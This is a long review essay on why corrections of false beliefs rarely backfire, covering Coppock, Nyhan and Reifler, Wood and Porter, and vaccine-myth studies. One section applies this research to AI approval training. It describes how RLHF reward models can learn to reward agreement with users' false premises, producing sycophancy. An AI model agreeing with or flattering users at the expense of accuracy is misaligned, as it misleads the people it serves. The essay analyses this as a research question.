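# The rarity of the backfire effect, and why people dislike messages that still change their beliefs

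## Background: beliefs, attitudes, ratings and AI trained on approval

A backfire effect occurs when correcting a false belief makes the belief stronger. A correction here is any information stating that a claim a person may believe is false or misleading. Around 2010 the effect worried scholars and fact-checkers, and some people took it as a reason to leave false claims uncorrected. Later experiments mostly failed to find it. *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) reviewed the literature and concluded that backfire effects "are not a robust empirical phenomenon". People do dislike being contradicted, though, and they give lower ratings to the person or text that contradicts them. This dislike now has practical consequences because developers train many AI systems on what people approve of.

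### An uncle at Thanksgiving

The political scientist Alexander Coppock begins *Persuasion in Parallel* (2019) with a thought experiment about a family dinner. An uncle argues that the United States must build a wall on the Mexican border because criminal immigrants are taking over the country. He cites half-remembered crime statistics from television. His listener, a typical progressive, is furious and feels further from the uncle's view than before. Coppock then imagines a world in which the uncle missed the dinner, and asks the listener the same three questions in both worlds, each answered on a scale from 1 to 100.

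| Question | Uncle absent | Uncle present | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support for the wall | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Support for other spending on border security | 20 | 25 | +5 |
| Liking for the uncle | 90 | 8 | −82 |

Coppock invented these numbers, so they are not evidence, but they illustrate how one conversation can move a listener towards part of what the speaker wants while ruining the listener's opinion of the speaker.

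Support for border spending is an attitude, meaning how far a person favours or opposes a policy, person or group. Liking for the uncle is a rating, meaning a judgement of a message or its source, for example as accurate, fair, convincing or enjoyable. A belief is how likely a person thinks a factual claim is to be true. None of Coppock's three questions measures a belief, though a fourth could have, for example by asking how likely it is that terrorists can enter the country easily. Coppock does suggest that a belief changed, since he attributes the five-point rise to security threats that the argument brought to the listener's attention. He adds that the uncle's arguments could have this effect whether or not they were accurate. The uncle is therefore delivering a disconfirming message rather than a correction. Such a message contradicts what its hearer already believes or favours, and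 it may be true or false.

Beliefs can also change without a detectable change in attitudes. For *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) surveyed 2,122 Americans in June 2016, shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando. They randomly assigned people to see graphs that favoured gun control, graphs that counted against it, or no graphs, and presented the graphs as findings from a fictitious academic article. They then measured belief separately from attitude, which they scored with an index of four policy questions. Average belief was 0.69 in the group without graphs and 0.62 in the group that saw the evidence against gun control, a gap about two and a half times its standard error. The same groups scored −0.03 and 0.00 on the attitude index, a gap smaller than the sampling error on either average. The evidence against gun control shifted what people believed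 but had no detectable effect on the policies they wanted. This is not very surprising, since a view on gun policy also depends on values, which a graph of homicides does not address.

### What it means to "reject" evidence

Scholars and journalists often write that people "reject" evidence they do not like. Coppock objects to the word because a writer may have measured only that people disliked the evidence, but a reader will take "reject" to mean that the evidence had no effect, or even strengthened the original view. In the uncle's case, the listener would have rejected the argument in the sense of despising it, but still moved five points on border spending.

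The confusion also appears in some theories of political judgement. In Milton Lodge and Charles Taber's "John Q. Public" model, a bad feeling about a message transfers to the policy it recommends, so an unpleasant argument for a policy should make people like the policy less. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, a later draft of the same book, Coppock (2021) replies that such theories mistake people's feelings about messages and messengers for the persuasive effect of the messages. If he is right, a low rating alone is no reason to expect that the message hardened anyone's beliefs. Settling the question takes experiments that record both how people rate a message and how it changes their views.

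One number in the uncle story moves against the message, as the listener's support for the wall falls from 2 to 1. Coppock calls any such change in an attitude or belief a backlash. He attributes this one to a group cue, which is information about which people hold a position. The listener comes to associate the wall more closely with bigotry and infers that it must be a bad idea if bigoted people want it.

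Group cues can produce real backlash. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports ten survey experiments on Covid-19 messages with 85,191 American respondents. In October 2020, an endorsement of the vaccine by Donald Trump made Republicans more willing to take it and Democrats less willing. In April 2021, endorsements by Barack Obama and Joe Biden lowered willingness among the still unvaccinated in both parties, which surprised the researchers. Factual information and official guidance, where they had an effect, moved people of all parties in the same direction by similar amounts, though some messages had almost no effect on anyone. The experiments measured intentions to vaccinate and views on masks, so the endorsement results do not show that anyone came to believe a false claim more strongly.

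Coppock's results are limited in reach because he deliberately leaves out group cues. *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023) is a discussion of his finished book in which the political scientists John Sides and Eunji Kim pressed this point. Kim thought that most persuasive messages in the current media contain such cues. A finding about information on its own may therefore apply to rather little of ordinary political argument. It applies better to fact-checks, though they also have sources that readers may have views about.

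### Backfire as a causal quantity

The two worlds of the thought experiment give the definition of a backfire effect. For a given false claim:

*effect of the correction = average belief with the correction − average belief without it*

Belief here means belief in the false claim, so a positive difference means the correction backfired and a negative one means it worked.

Suppose that people who see no correction put the chance that a false claim is true at 60 out of 100, on average. If people who see the correction average 66, it has backfired by six points. If they average 60, it has had no effect. If they average 55, they have partly changed their minds. They still think the claim is more likely true than false, so an observer without the comparison group might call the correction a failure, but their belief is five points lower than it would have been. People may also accept that a claim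 is false but keep using it in later reasoning. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, and it can occur after a correction that lowered belief.

People easily confuse these outcomes. A person can be stubborn, even unreasonably so, without any correction backfiring, yet theories of motivated reasoning, which hold that people process evidence to reach the conclusions they want, are often said to predict backfire. In the discussion of Coppock's book, Diana Mutz said she had thought such reasoning led to null effects, though not necessarily to backlash. Andrew Little, who builds formal models of motivated reasoning, said that it will often weaken the effect of information but that it is hard to make the models produce backlash.

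Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a correction, so experimenters assign the correction at random and compare group averages. This estimates the average effect but not the effect on each individual. If a correction lowers belief by ten points for 90 people out of 100 and raises it by twenty points for the other ten, the average effect is a fall of seven points, which hides the ten backfires. Guess and Coppock deal with this partly by estimating effects separately for people who supported and people who opposed a policy beforehand, since most theories predict backlash among those whose opinions the evidence contradicts. They acknowledge that a precisely estimated average in the wrong direction shows that at least some people backfired, but no number of averages in the right direction can prove that nobody did. About the strongest claim such evidence can support is that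 backfire is rare.

Coppock illustrates the method with an attitude, support for a flat income tax. He and two colleagues had some people read a newspaper article in which Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, argued for the tax, and then asked them and a control group to rate their support on a scale from 1 to 7. Among 860 people recruited online, the article raised support by 1.13 points for Republicans and 0.54 for Democrats. Among 518 policy professionals, the rises were 0.52 and 0.29. Ten days later, all four effects were smaller but still positive. Democrats moved only about half as far as Republicans, and the estimate for Democratic professionals was not clearly different from zero, so Coppock's description of the two parties as moving in parallel is a little generous. The case against backlash is stronger, because a backlash would have made the estimated effect on Democrats negative, and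 it was positive in both samples.

### Training on approval, and the argument to be examined

Developers shape many AI models through approval training, in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly or prefer. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same prompt and choose the one they like better. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to give high scores to the kinds of answer people tend to choose. They then adjust the first model until its answers score well. The kinds of answer that people dislike score low and tend to become rarer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that if people's choices favour answers that accept a question's premise, the reward model can learn to reward agreement, and training against it can then increase agreement even with false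 premises. The result is usually called sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy.

Put together with the research on corrections, this suggests an argument with three premises.

1. People give lower ratings to messages that disagree with them.
2. Approval training suppresses the kinds of answer that people rate low.
3. Disagreement rarely entrenches a false belief.

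Approval training therefore penalizes disagreement whether or not it harms people's beliefs. A model can lose approval for telling someone they are wrong even when this makes their beliefs more accurate or, at worst, leaves them unchanged.

Evidence from outside laboratory studies of politics also supports the claim about ratings. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of existing human preference data, which found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's views. The uncle's case may be different, however, because the person whose choice enters the training data may not be the one who holds the belief. A paid rater who reads someone else's mistaken question has no pride at stake, and may well prefer the answer that points out the mistake. How heavily training penalises disagreement depends on how often raters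 still prefer agreement, and on what else the developer rewards, including accuracy.

Researchers now largely agree that corrections rarely entrench the beliefs they target. Skeptical Science's *The Debunking Handbook 2020* advises fact-checkers not to hold back from correcting for fear of backfire, which occurs "only occasionally". *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) likewise describes a consensus that backfire happens only in limited circumstances, but notes that some researchers still defend it as a genuine phenomenon. Most of this work used short written corrections, and a conversation with a chatbot could in principle have a different effect.

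"Harm to belief" should also be read narrowly here, because the argument concerns only disagreement that is correct. Coppock stresses that false information persuades people just as true information does, so an AI model that wrongly contradicts a user may talk the user out of a true belief. That harm is serious, but it results from ordinary persuasion, not backfire. The argument also leaves open whether low ratings reflect other things worth avoiding, such as rudeness or an answer so irritating that the user stops reading.

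Even on that reading, the conclusion does not quite follow from the premises. Backfire could be rare but concentrated in the exchanges that people rate worst. The penalty would then roughly track harm, because it would fall hardest on the few answers that do entrench a false belief. Ruling this out requires knowing how beliefs changed among the people who disliked the message most.

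## The Iraq weapons correction and the attempts to repeat it

The idea that corrections backfire on the people who least want to hear them became well known through a few small experiments on American students. In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) grouped readers by ideology to look separately at those whose politics made a false claim attractive. Two of their corrections backfired among conservatives. One was about tax cuts, and the other, which became famous, was about the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction just before the 2003 US invasion.

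### The student experiments

The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler wanted to test corrections as people usually encounter them. Earlier experimenters had mostly told participants the right answer outright, but newspaper readers tend to find a correction inside a report that also quotes the politician who made the claim. Nyhan and Reifler therefore wrote mock news articles, using text from real ones where they could. Every participant read a politician's misleading statement, and for a randomly chosen group the article also corrected it. Participants then rated their agreement with the false claim from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They were not asked before reading because people tend to stick to a first answer, which could have hidden either a successful correction or a backfire.

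The participants were undergraduates at a Catholic university in the Midwest who took part online for course credit. In autumn 2005, 130 of them read about a campaign speech in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war by citing "a real risk" that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. The correction reported that Charles Duelfer, an adviser to the Central Intelligence Agency, had found that Iraq had no stockpiles of illicit weapons at the time of the invasion and no programme to make them. Participants then judged a statement that Iraq had an active weapons programme, the ability to produce weapons and large stockpiles, but that "Saddam Hussein was able to hide or destroy these weapons" right before American forces arrived.

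Among the 33 conservatives, 32% of those who read the uncorrected article agreed with this statement, compared with 64% of those who read the correction. Among the other 97 participants, 22% agreed without the correction and 13% with it.

In spring 2006 the researchers ran three more experiments on 197 students:

- **Iraqi weapons again.** They used a similar quotation from Bush, a shorter correction, and a simpler statement that left out the hiding and destroying.
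- **Tax cuts.** Bush said that his tax cuts had helped to increase government revenue. The correction pointed out that revenue fell from $2 trillion in 2000 to $1.8 trillion in 2003, and that in 2004 it was at its lowest since 1959 as a share of the economy.
- **Stem cells.** This claim was meant to appeal to liberals. Senator John Kerry promised to lift the "ban on stem cell research", and the correction explained that Bush had limited federal funding but left private funding alone.

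The tax correction backfired too. Among 60 conservatives, agreement that the tax cuts had raised revenue was 36% without the correction and 67% with it. Among the other 136 students, it was 31% without the correction and 28% with it.

Percentages throw away some of the information in a five-point scale, so the main analysis was a regression, which also adjusted for political knowledge. It allowed the effect of a correction to vary with ideology, which the researchers scored from −3 (very liberal) to +3 (very conservative):

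*effect of the correction = b₁ + b₃ × ideology*

Here *b₁* is the effect on a centrist, and *b₃* is how much the effect changes with each step to the right. A positive effect is a backfire, and Nyhan and Reifler called it resistance when the effect was zero among the people inclined to believe the claim. Their published coefficients give these effects on agreement with the false claim, in points on the five-point scale:

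| Experiment | Very liberal | Centrist | Very conservative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iraqi weapons, autumn 2005 | −0.84 | +0.24 | +1.32 |
| Iraqi weapons, spring 2006 | +0.62 | −0.16 | −0.93 |
| Tax cuts | −0.45 | +0.15 | +0.74 |
| Stem cell "ban" | +0.10 | −0.40 | −0.89 |

The increase in false belief after the correction was statistically significant for everyone right of centre in the first weapons experiment, and for students who called themselves conservative or very conservative in the tax experiment. Liberals resisted the stem cell correction, but it did not backfire among them.

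In the second weapons experiment, run at the same university a few months after the first, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe the claim rather than more likely. The researchers suggested that this was because the Bush administration had by then moved away from weapons as its reason for the war, because conservatives cared less about Iraq in 2006, or because the simpler statement left less room for argument. They then looked for backfire among conservatives who named Iraq as the country's most important problem, but there were only eight. The estimated effect was in the direction of backfire but was not significant, and the researchers admitted that this analysis pushed the data "to the limit".

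The regression fits a straight line across all seven ideological positions, so if a correction works very well at one end, the line can show a backfire at the other end even when nobody there has changed their beliefs. This may be why very liberal students appear to backfire in the second weapons experiment. Nyhan and Reifler noticed a significant increase among liberals who did not rank Iraq first, but gave it little weight because the raw data showed no clear difference. The raw data support the two conservative backfires better, since the percentages roughly doubled. But with only 33 conservatives split between two groups, the doubling on Iraqi weapons amounts to about five people answering differently.

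The researchers proposed that people argue back in their heads. Someone who works hard to rebut an unwelcome fact may end up with more arguments for their original view, and so hold it more strongly. The researchers doubted that simple distrust of the media explained the effect, because people who distrust an article should ignore it, not move the other way. In 2006 they randomly attributed the articles to the *New York Times* or FoxNews.com, and the source made no detectable difference. But they did not record what arguments the students thought of, and they reported no ratings of the articles, so we cannot know from these experiments whether the students whose original beliefs grew stronger were also the ones who most disliked what they read.

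### Fifty-two issues without a backfire

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later set out to learn which issues trigger the backfire effect in liberals and which trigger it in conservatives. Their paper, *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2016; final version 2019), reported five experiments with more than 10,100 people on 52 issues, and no correction backfired on any of them.

They had picked issues on which they expected to reproduce the backfire effect. In an interview with Poynter (2016), an American journalism institute, they said they had tested the most controversial statements by the most controversial people, at the height of the presidential primaries. They also corrected claims that a politician had only implied. Hillary Clinton, for example, had spoken of an "epidemic of gun violence", though by Wood's account such violence had halved over twenty years. Critics objected that Clinton had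 not literally said anything false. Wood replied that people had responded the same way in separate tests of corrections to literal claims.

*The backfire effect is elusive* (Mind Hacks, 2018) reports that liberals moved significantly towards the correction on 85% of the issues, moderates on 96% and conservatives on 83%, with no detectable change on the rest. These figures don't measure how far anyone moved, so people may still have been quite biased. Wood told Poynter that people were "extra happy" to accept a correction when it contradicted the other side. Motivated reasoning seems to have weakened unwelcome corrections without making them backfire, which is roughly what Diana Mutz and Andrew Little expected in the discussion of Coppock's book.

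Sippitt (2019), in *The backfire effect*, a review for the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports that some of Wood and Porter's corrections stood alone and others sat inside mock news articles. Some politely cited public records, while others called a claim "plainly false". Wood and Porter also asked people how relevant each correction was to the claim it addressed. Corrections that people considered only loosely related changed beliefs about as much as those they considered closely related. Relevance differs from fairness or likeability, but in this case a poor rating did not go with a smaller effect on belief.

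Few people argued themselves into a stronger false belief, perhaps because most people avoid the mental effort of arguing against a correction. Flynn and Li take the findings to support this idea in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, a summary that borrows the paper's title. The explanation fits the results well, and it would also explain why the few apparent backfires tend to involve people who care a lot about politics and have arguments ready.

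### The weapons question, reworded

Accounts of what Wood and Porter found on Iraqi weapons disagree because their paper changed. The version they presented in 2016 covered 8,100 people and 36 issues, and Poynter reported that it found a backfire only on the weapons claim. The backfire appeared with a long, convoluted question and disappeared with a simpler one. People still cite that result as "one issue in 36". The final paper reports no backfire on any of its 52 issues, including Iraqi weapons.

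According to Sippitt, the final paper used both the original statement from 2005 and a plainer one, that "US forces did not find weapons of mass destruction". The correction had no detectable effect on anyone's response to the original statement. On the plainer one, liberals moved towards the correction and conservatives did not. So conservatives resisted this correction, as Nyhan and Reifler would have predicted, but it did not make their belief stronger.

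The wording matters because the original statement makes several claims at once. A person could accept that nobody found any weapons and still agree with it, since it offers a reason why nobody found them. The correction may even have encouraged agreement, because it mentioned that Saddam had decided to destroy known stockpiles in the 1990s, and a hurried reader could take this as support for the statement's claim about destroying weapons. This cannot be the whole explanation, as the other students read the same words and agreed less often. But because of this ambiguity, a higher score on this question may not reflect a stronger false belief. The question is also easy to misremember. Wood and Porter write in their abstract that conservatives in the original experiment became more convinced "that such weapons had been found", but the experiment did not ask them about that.

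Wood and Porter also varied the complexity of six other claims. No version produced a backfire, though corrections had less effect on conservatives when the claim was more complex. Vague or complicated wording may therefore help people keep a belief without strengthening it.

The correction may still have really backfired among the students in 2005. Porter suggested to Poynter that the Iraq war may have been a singular event that kept feelings high for years under an intensely partisan administration, which an experiment a decade later could not recreate. But conservatives accepted the correction in Nyhan and Reifler's own second attempt, only months after the first, so feelings about the war would have had to cool remarkably fast to explain the difference. It seems more likely that the first result arose by chance in a small sample, perhaps helped by an ambiguous question.

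### Whether online participants just go along

Four of Wood and Porter's five experiments relied entirely on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people are paid to take surveys. Sippitt notes that conservatives are underrepresented there, and that some participants have taken so many surveys that they answer according to what they think the researcher expects. That is easy to guess after reading a correction. If participants were only trying to please the researcher, their answers would move towards the correction even though their beliefs did not change, and a real backfire could go unnoticed.

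Wood and Porter's fifth experiment compared 1,000 people from Mechanical Turk with 1,000 from a nationally representative sample. The two groups responded similarly to corrections, though centrists on Mechanical Turk were slightly more responsive. This largely resolves the worry that the results were peculiar to Mechanical Turk. It does less to resolve the broader worry that anyone who answers surveys may be trying to please the researchers, since people in a national sample also know they are in a study.

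Other evidence suggests that participants weren't simply trying to please the researchers. The students in the 2005 study also took part online and had similar reasons to please, but the conservatives among them still gave answers that went against the correction. In a 2016 test of a fact-check of Donald Trump, his supporters called the article unfair even though their beliefs became more accurate. People who only wanted to please the researchers would be unlikely to criticize the article.

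Survey answers can also be insincere in the opposite direction. A conservative annoyed by an article might tick "strongly agree" in protest, which would look the same as a backfire. Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, reviewed experiments that paid people for correct answers to factual questions. The payments usually narrowed the gap between the parties, but they reduced false beliefs on prominent disputes only modestly. Nyhan concluded that most people mean what they say on such questions. Still, a few protest answers could matter a good deal in a group of 33.

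### Later tests, and how much corrections change belief

Sippitt examined seven prominent experimental papers on corrections and found evidence of backfire in two, the original and one from 2012. For the 2012 paper, Nyhan, Reifler and Peter Ubel showed about 900 Americans an article on Sarah Palin's false claim that Barack Obama's health reform would create "death panels" of bureaucrats who would decide whether a patient's care should continue. The correction backfired only among Palin's supporters who knew a lot about politics. Such people could have counterarguments ready, so the result fits the theory, but they were a small subgroup of one sample.

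Political knowledge had the reverse effect in a longer experiment by Nyhan and Reifler during the 2014 congressional campaign. Over several surveys, they gave a representative panel of 1,000 Americans either PolitiFact fact-checks or unrelated press releases, then tested their beliefs in a final survey in November. According to Sippitt, the fact-checks raised the share of correct answers by 17 percentage points among people with high political knowledge and by 11 points among those with low knowledge. The party people supported made little difference overall. The participants probably read more carefully than most people would, because anyone who failed a question about a fact-check had to read it again. The claims were often by little-known state politicians, so participants may not have felt strongly about them.

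Briony Swire and three colleagues tested more heated material, using true and false statements from Trump's 2016 campaign. About 1,800 people from Mechanical Turk, and later about 1,000 from a national online sample, judged each statement before and after learning whether it was true. Democrats and Republicans both changed their beliefs substantially, although some of the change had faded a week later. Neither group changed its voting preferences.

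The evidence from other countries in Sippitt's review is encouraging but limited. Some of the same researchers tested 370 Australians on statements by the leaders of the two main parties. Corrections reduced belief in false claims to equally low levels on the left and the right. They had more effect on claims by a politician the participant favoured, mainly on the left, because people had believed those claims more in the first place. The researchers thought few of the claims touched on strong beliefs. In a British experiment in 2013, people who received figures on unemployment and economic growth generally came to hold more accurate beliefs about the economy, whatever they had thought before. Neither study provides much evidence about countries with a very different press or politics.

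Baxter-King and colleagues ran larger and more recent experiments on Covid-19, in which facts tended to move people of all parties in the same direction. These experiments are only indirect evidence here because they did not measure belief in false claims.

Nyhan cites two meta-analyses that pool the results of earlier experiments, one by Man-pui Sally Chan and colleagues (2017) and one by Nathan Walter and Sheila Murphy (2018). They found corrections moderately effective overall, but less so on real-world politics. Nyhan warns that even these averages may be too high, because studies that find an effect are easier to publish. The gains of 11 to 17 points from PolitiFact's fact-checks are therefore probably towards the upper end of what to expect from political corrections in ordinary life, where people aren't required to read them twice.

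Nyhan also describes how people who have accepted an unwelcome fact often shift the blame for it to the other side, or say they distrust the information they have just learned. People can therefore have a low opinion of a correction that changes their beliefs, and that opinion may partly be a way of coping with the change.

### How two results became a general rule

The weapons result was reported in the press before the paper was published. Mother Jones' *The Backfire Effect* (2008) repeated the journalist Shankar Vedantam's report that a refutation had raised the share of conservatives who believed Iraq had hidden or destroyed its weapons from 34% to 64%. After the paper came out, ABC News told its audience that people ignore or twist facts that contradict their beliefs. By late 2016 other scholars had cited the paper 462 times, and Poynter acknowledged that the backfire effect had shaped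 advice to journalists that it had published. In 2018 the *New York Times* columnist Nicholas Kristof was still citing the effect as a reason fact-checking does not work very well.

According to Nyhan, people covering the paper wrongly took it to show that all corrections are counterproductive and that backfire is the main reason false beliefs last. By his count, corrections backfired in two of the project's five experiments. The five include an experiment, mentioned only in a footnote of the published paper, on a claim from a Michael Moore film.

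The paper's conclusions were mostly careful, stating that corrections "can sometimes" increase false beliefs in the group most likely to hold them. But its abstract reported "several instances" of backfire, and its final paragraph warned that attempts to correct people might only make matters worse, so the journalists were not entirely to blame for the misreading. The Logic of Science's *Is the “backfire effect” real?* (2026) was still answering readers who think correcting misinformation inevitably backfires.

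Many false beliefs persist even if corrections usually work. In a 2015 poll, 42% of Americans and 51% of Republicans still believed that American troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Nyhan thinks such beliefs survive mainly for reasons other than how people react when they are corrected.

Many people never see a correction. In the weeks before the 2016 election, fewer than half of the Americans who visited an untrustworthy website also visited a major national fact-checking site. Of those who read an article there that fact-checkers had examined, only 3% read the fact-check.

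Corrections can also wear off. In April 2011 Obama released his long-form birth certificate, about as strong a correction as possible. Belief that he was born in the United States rose right afterwards, but by 2012 it had fallen back to its earlier level. This wasn't a backfire, because belief didn't end up lower than it was before the correction.

Politicians and sympathetic media keep repeating the false claim to people who trust them, and one fact-check has to compete with that repetition. Nyhan grants that lack of careful thought also plays some role, since people tend to believe headlines they have seen before. Polls alone can't separate these causes. For example, belief that Obama was born in the United States could have fallen again because people forgot the certificate or because they kept hearing that it was fake.

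Nyhan proposes putting more pressure on the politicians who spread false claims. In autumn 2016, when Trump finally disavowed the claim about Obama's birth, public belief in it seems to have fallen. A field experiment also suggests that politicians respond to such pressure. State legislators were less likely to make claims that fact-checkers or others publicly questioned if researchers had reminded them of the damage fact-checkers could do to their reputations.

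## Vaccine and myth corrections: how apparent backfire arises

After the Iraq weapons experiments, the best-known evidence for backfire came from corrections of myths about vaccines. In some of this research, people came to doubt a myth about a vaccine but became less willing to get vaccinated, so the backfire was in their plans rather than their beliefs. Vaccine research also produced a second theory of backfire, that a correction can fail simply because it repeats the myth.

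### Less belief in the myth, less willingness to vaccinate

In October 2012, 43% of a nationally representative sample of 1,000 American adults said the claim that a flu vaccine can give you the flu was somewhat or very accurate (Nyhan and Reifler, 2015, *Does Correcting Myths about the Flu Vaccine Work?*).

The researchers first asked people how worried they were about serious side effects from vaccines in general, then randomly assigned them to three groups. One group read that the viruses in a flu shot are dead and that those in the nasal spray are too weak to cause flu, a correction taken almost word for word from the website of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Another group read about the dangers of flu, and the third read nothing. Everyone then answered questions about whether they would get vaccinated, how safe the vaccine was, and whether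 it could give people flu.

The message about dangers had no detectable effect. The correction reduced belief in the myth, but it also reduced the intention to vaccinate among the 24% of people who had said they were very or extremely worried about side effects:

| | Less worried people | Very worried people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Believe the vaccine can give you flu | 39% → 27% | 70% → 51% |
| Likely to get vaccinated | No detectable change | 46% → 27% |

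The fall in intention is not a backfire effect, because belief in the myth fell in the same group. Sippitt's definition also excludes such results, though they matter a great deal to health agencies.

Nyhan and Reifler inferred that worried people had defended their reluctance by thinking of other concerns. The correction may have raised some of these concerns, since it mentioned sore arms, runny noses and headaches. But worried people who read it did not rate the vaccine as any less safe than worried people who read nothing, which is some evidence against both explanations. Nobody asked participants what they thought of the text, so we don't know whether those who became less willing to get the vaccine also disliked the message.

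The evidence for the fall in intention is also weak. The study included only 226 very worried people, about 75 in each group, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect only just excluded zero. The effect had almost disappeared in a November follow-up, but so many of the most worried people had dropped out by then that the researchers drew no conclusions from the follow-up.

An earlier experiment by Nyhan, Reifler and two colleagues had found the same pattern with the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). Parents became less likely to believe that the vaccine causes autism, but those with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines became less willing to use it. This gives some reason to take the flu result seriously. However, *The limitations of the backfire effect* (Haglin, 2017) repeated the flu experiment. According to the 2020 review by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, it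 used identical methods and vaccine questions and found no evidence of backfire. Because the original flu effect was close to the threshold for significance, the failure to replicate it counts heavily against it.

### Whether repeating a myth makes it feel truer

People are more likely to believe a statement they have seen or heard before, even if it is false. Psychologists call this well-established finding the illusory truth effect. A correction usually has to repeat the myth, and someone who reads that apricot seeds do not cure cancer may later remember only that apricot seeds have something to do with curing cancer. If the repetition strengthens belief in the myth more than the correction weakens it, the person will end up believing it more. This is called the familiarity backfire effect. Unlike the backfire that Nyhan and Reifler proposed, it does not require anyone to feel threatened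 or to argue back.

The idea that repeating a myth to correct it can backfire comes mainly from an unpublished study of a flu vaccine flyer by Ian Skurnik, Carolyn Yoon and Norbert Schwarz. The flyer set out "myths" beside "facts". Half an hour later, readers misremembered a substantial share of the myths as facts, and they had less favourable attitudes to the vaccine than people who had not seen the flyer. Because of these results, several guides advised communicators to avoid repeating myths.

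Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, describe other researchers' tests of the idea. In 2013, Kenzie Cameron and colleagues compared several versions of a flu flyer, including the original. Every version reduced misconceptions a week later. The version with myths and facts did best, and a version with only facts did worst. Another team tested elderly participants, with delays of up to three weeks. Familiarity should matter most under these conditions, because people forget the details of a correction faster than they lose the sense of having heard a claim. Even so, belief in the myths stayed below its starting level.

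The strongest published evidence for the theory came from two studies by Sara Pluviano and colleagues, one of 120 people and one of 60 parents. In both, people who read vaccine myths paired with facts held stronger false beliefs about vaccines a week later than a control group. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, repeated the first study with 380 people in Britain. They measured each outcome with seven questions instead of Pluviano's one, and added a group that read only the myths, each labelled as a myth. This group should have been the most likely to show a backfire effect, because it had so little explanation to remember.

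No group showed a backfire effect, either immediately or after a week. The myths paired with facts reduced worry about side effects and belief that vaccines cause autism, though after a week the difference from the control group was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Nothing the participants read changed their willingness to vaccinate. The researchers also found no backfire among the third of participants with the strongest and most personally important doubts about vaccines, but this evidence is weaker because each group included only about 25 of these people.

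Some researchers still think that corrections backfire when people have never heard the myth before, because that is when it can gain the most familiarity. Schwarz and Madeline Jalbert are among those who defend familiarity backfire as real. Kevin Autry and Shea Duarte argue more specifically that earlier experiments failed to find the effect because they corrected stereotypes, or stated a claim and then tagged it as false, so readers could easily see what the correction was for. An unprompted denial, such as "the car was not blue" when nobody has suggested it was, takes more effort to understand, and that effort may fix the idea of a blue car in memory. They found this effect in one experiment, but it was not statistically significant in a second with a wider range of stories.

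Ecker and colleagues tested obscure claims on 1,718 people and found a small backfire in the first of three experiments but none in the other two. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023) then tested Autry and Duarte's argument more directly in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, using denials of things nobody had claimed. In one invented news report, a footballer misses a match, and the team's chairman says this was "not due to a failed drug test". Some readers had already read that a failed test was the reason, and others had not.

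In the first experiment, with 276 people, those who read only a denial were no more likely to name the denied cause than those who read nothing about it. For a second experiment, with 604 people, the researchers replaced the footballer story and one other with reports of a house fire and a car crash. Here a denial made readers less likely to accept the cause it denied. This benefit had gone after a week, but there was still no backfire. The researchers suspect that Autry and Duarte got their original result because the denials in that study seemed so odd that readers looked for a reason behind them, but they did not test this. They also think the result may have been chance.

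The same experiments showed the continued influence effect. In the first experiment, people who read both a false claim and its correction still brought up the claim more often than people who read only the correction. One explanation is that people dislike having no cause for an event, so they keep a discredited cause until they hear a better one. Another is that a question brings the familiar claim to mind automatically, while remembering that it was false takes effort.

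### Noisy questions

Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson also counted how many individuals showed more concern about vaccines immediately after reading than before. Among people who read myths paired with facts, 5% did, compared with 20% of the control group, which read unrelated advice about healthcare. The control group read no corrections, so something else must have raised their scores. The simplest explanation is that people don't answer the same question in exactly the same way twice.

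In their 2022 experiments, Swire-Thompson and colleagues measured how much this matters. They asked 388 Americans, and later another 532, to rate their belief in 21 false claims and 21 true ones from 0 to 10. Some claims were important and familiar, such as that women earn less than men for the same job. Others were trivial and obscure, such as that the British spread Marmite consists mainly of meat. Immediately after rating each claim, about half the participants learned whether it was true, while the rest got no feedback. Three weeks later, everyone rated the claims again.

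The researchers used the group without feedback to measure how reliable each question was, meaning how consistently people answer it when nobody has tried to change their minds. For each false claim, they correlated this group's first and second ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that people stayed in exactly the same order, from least to most convinced, and 0 would mean that the first ratings did not help predict the second.

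They then calculated a "backfire rate" for each claim, the percentage of people whose belief rose by at least two points after the correction. They ignored one-point rises because someone unsure between 7 and 8 could give either answer. The rate ranged from about 3% to 34% across claims.

Less reliable questions had higher backfire rates. The correlation across the 21 claims was −0.61 in the first experiment and −0.73 in the second, so differences in reliability accounted for 37% and 53% of the variation in backfire rates. A claim's importance to participants or to society had no detectable relationship with its backfire rate. Corrections also did not backfire more often on claims that people believed strongly. If anything, they backfired more often on claims that people had doubted from the start, which is the opposite of what a theory of threatened beliefs predicts.

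Novel claims had higher backfire rates, as the familiarity theory predicts. But people also answered questions about novel claims less consistently, which made the measurements less reliable. Once the researchers accounted for reliability, novelty explained no more of the variation in backfire rates in the first experiment and about 7% more of it in the second. With only 21 claims, they could not clearly separate the effects of novelty and reliability.

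The term "backfire rate" is a little misleading, because the corrections mostly did not cause these rises in belief. On average, 13% of corrected people in the first experiment and 14% in the second raised their belief by two points or more. Among people who received no correction, 24% and 25% did. No single claim had a significantly higher rate with a correction than without one.

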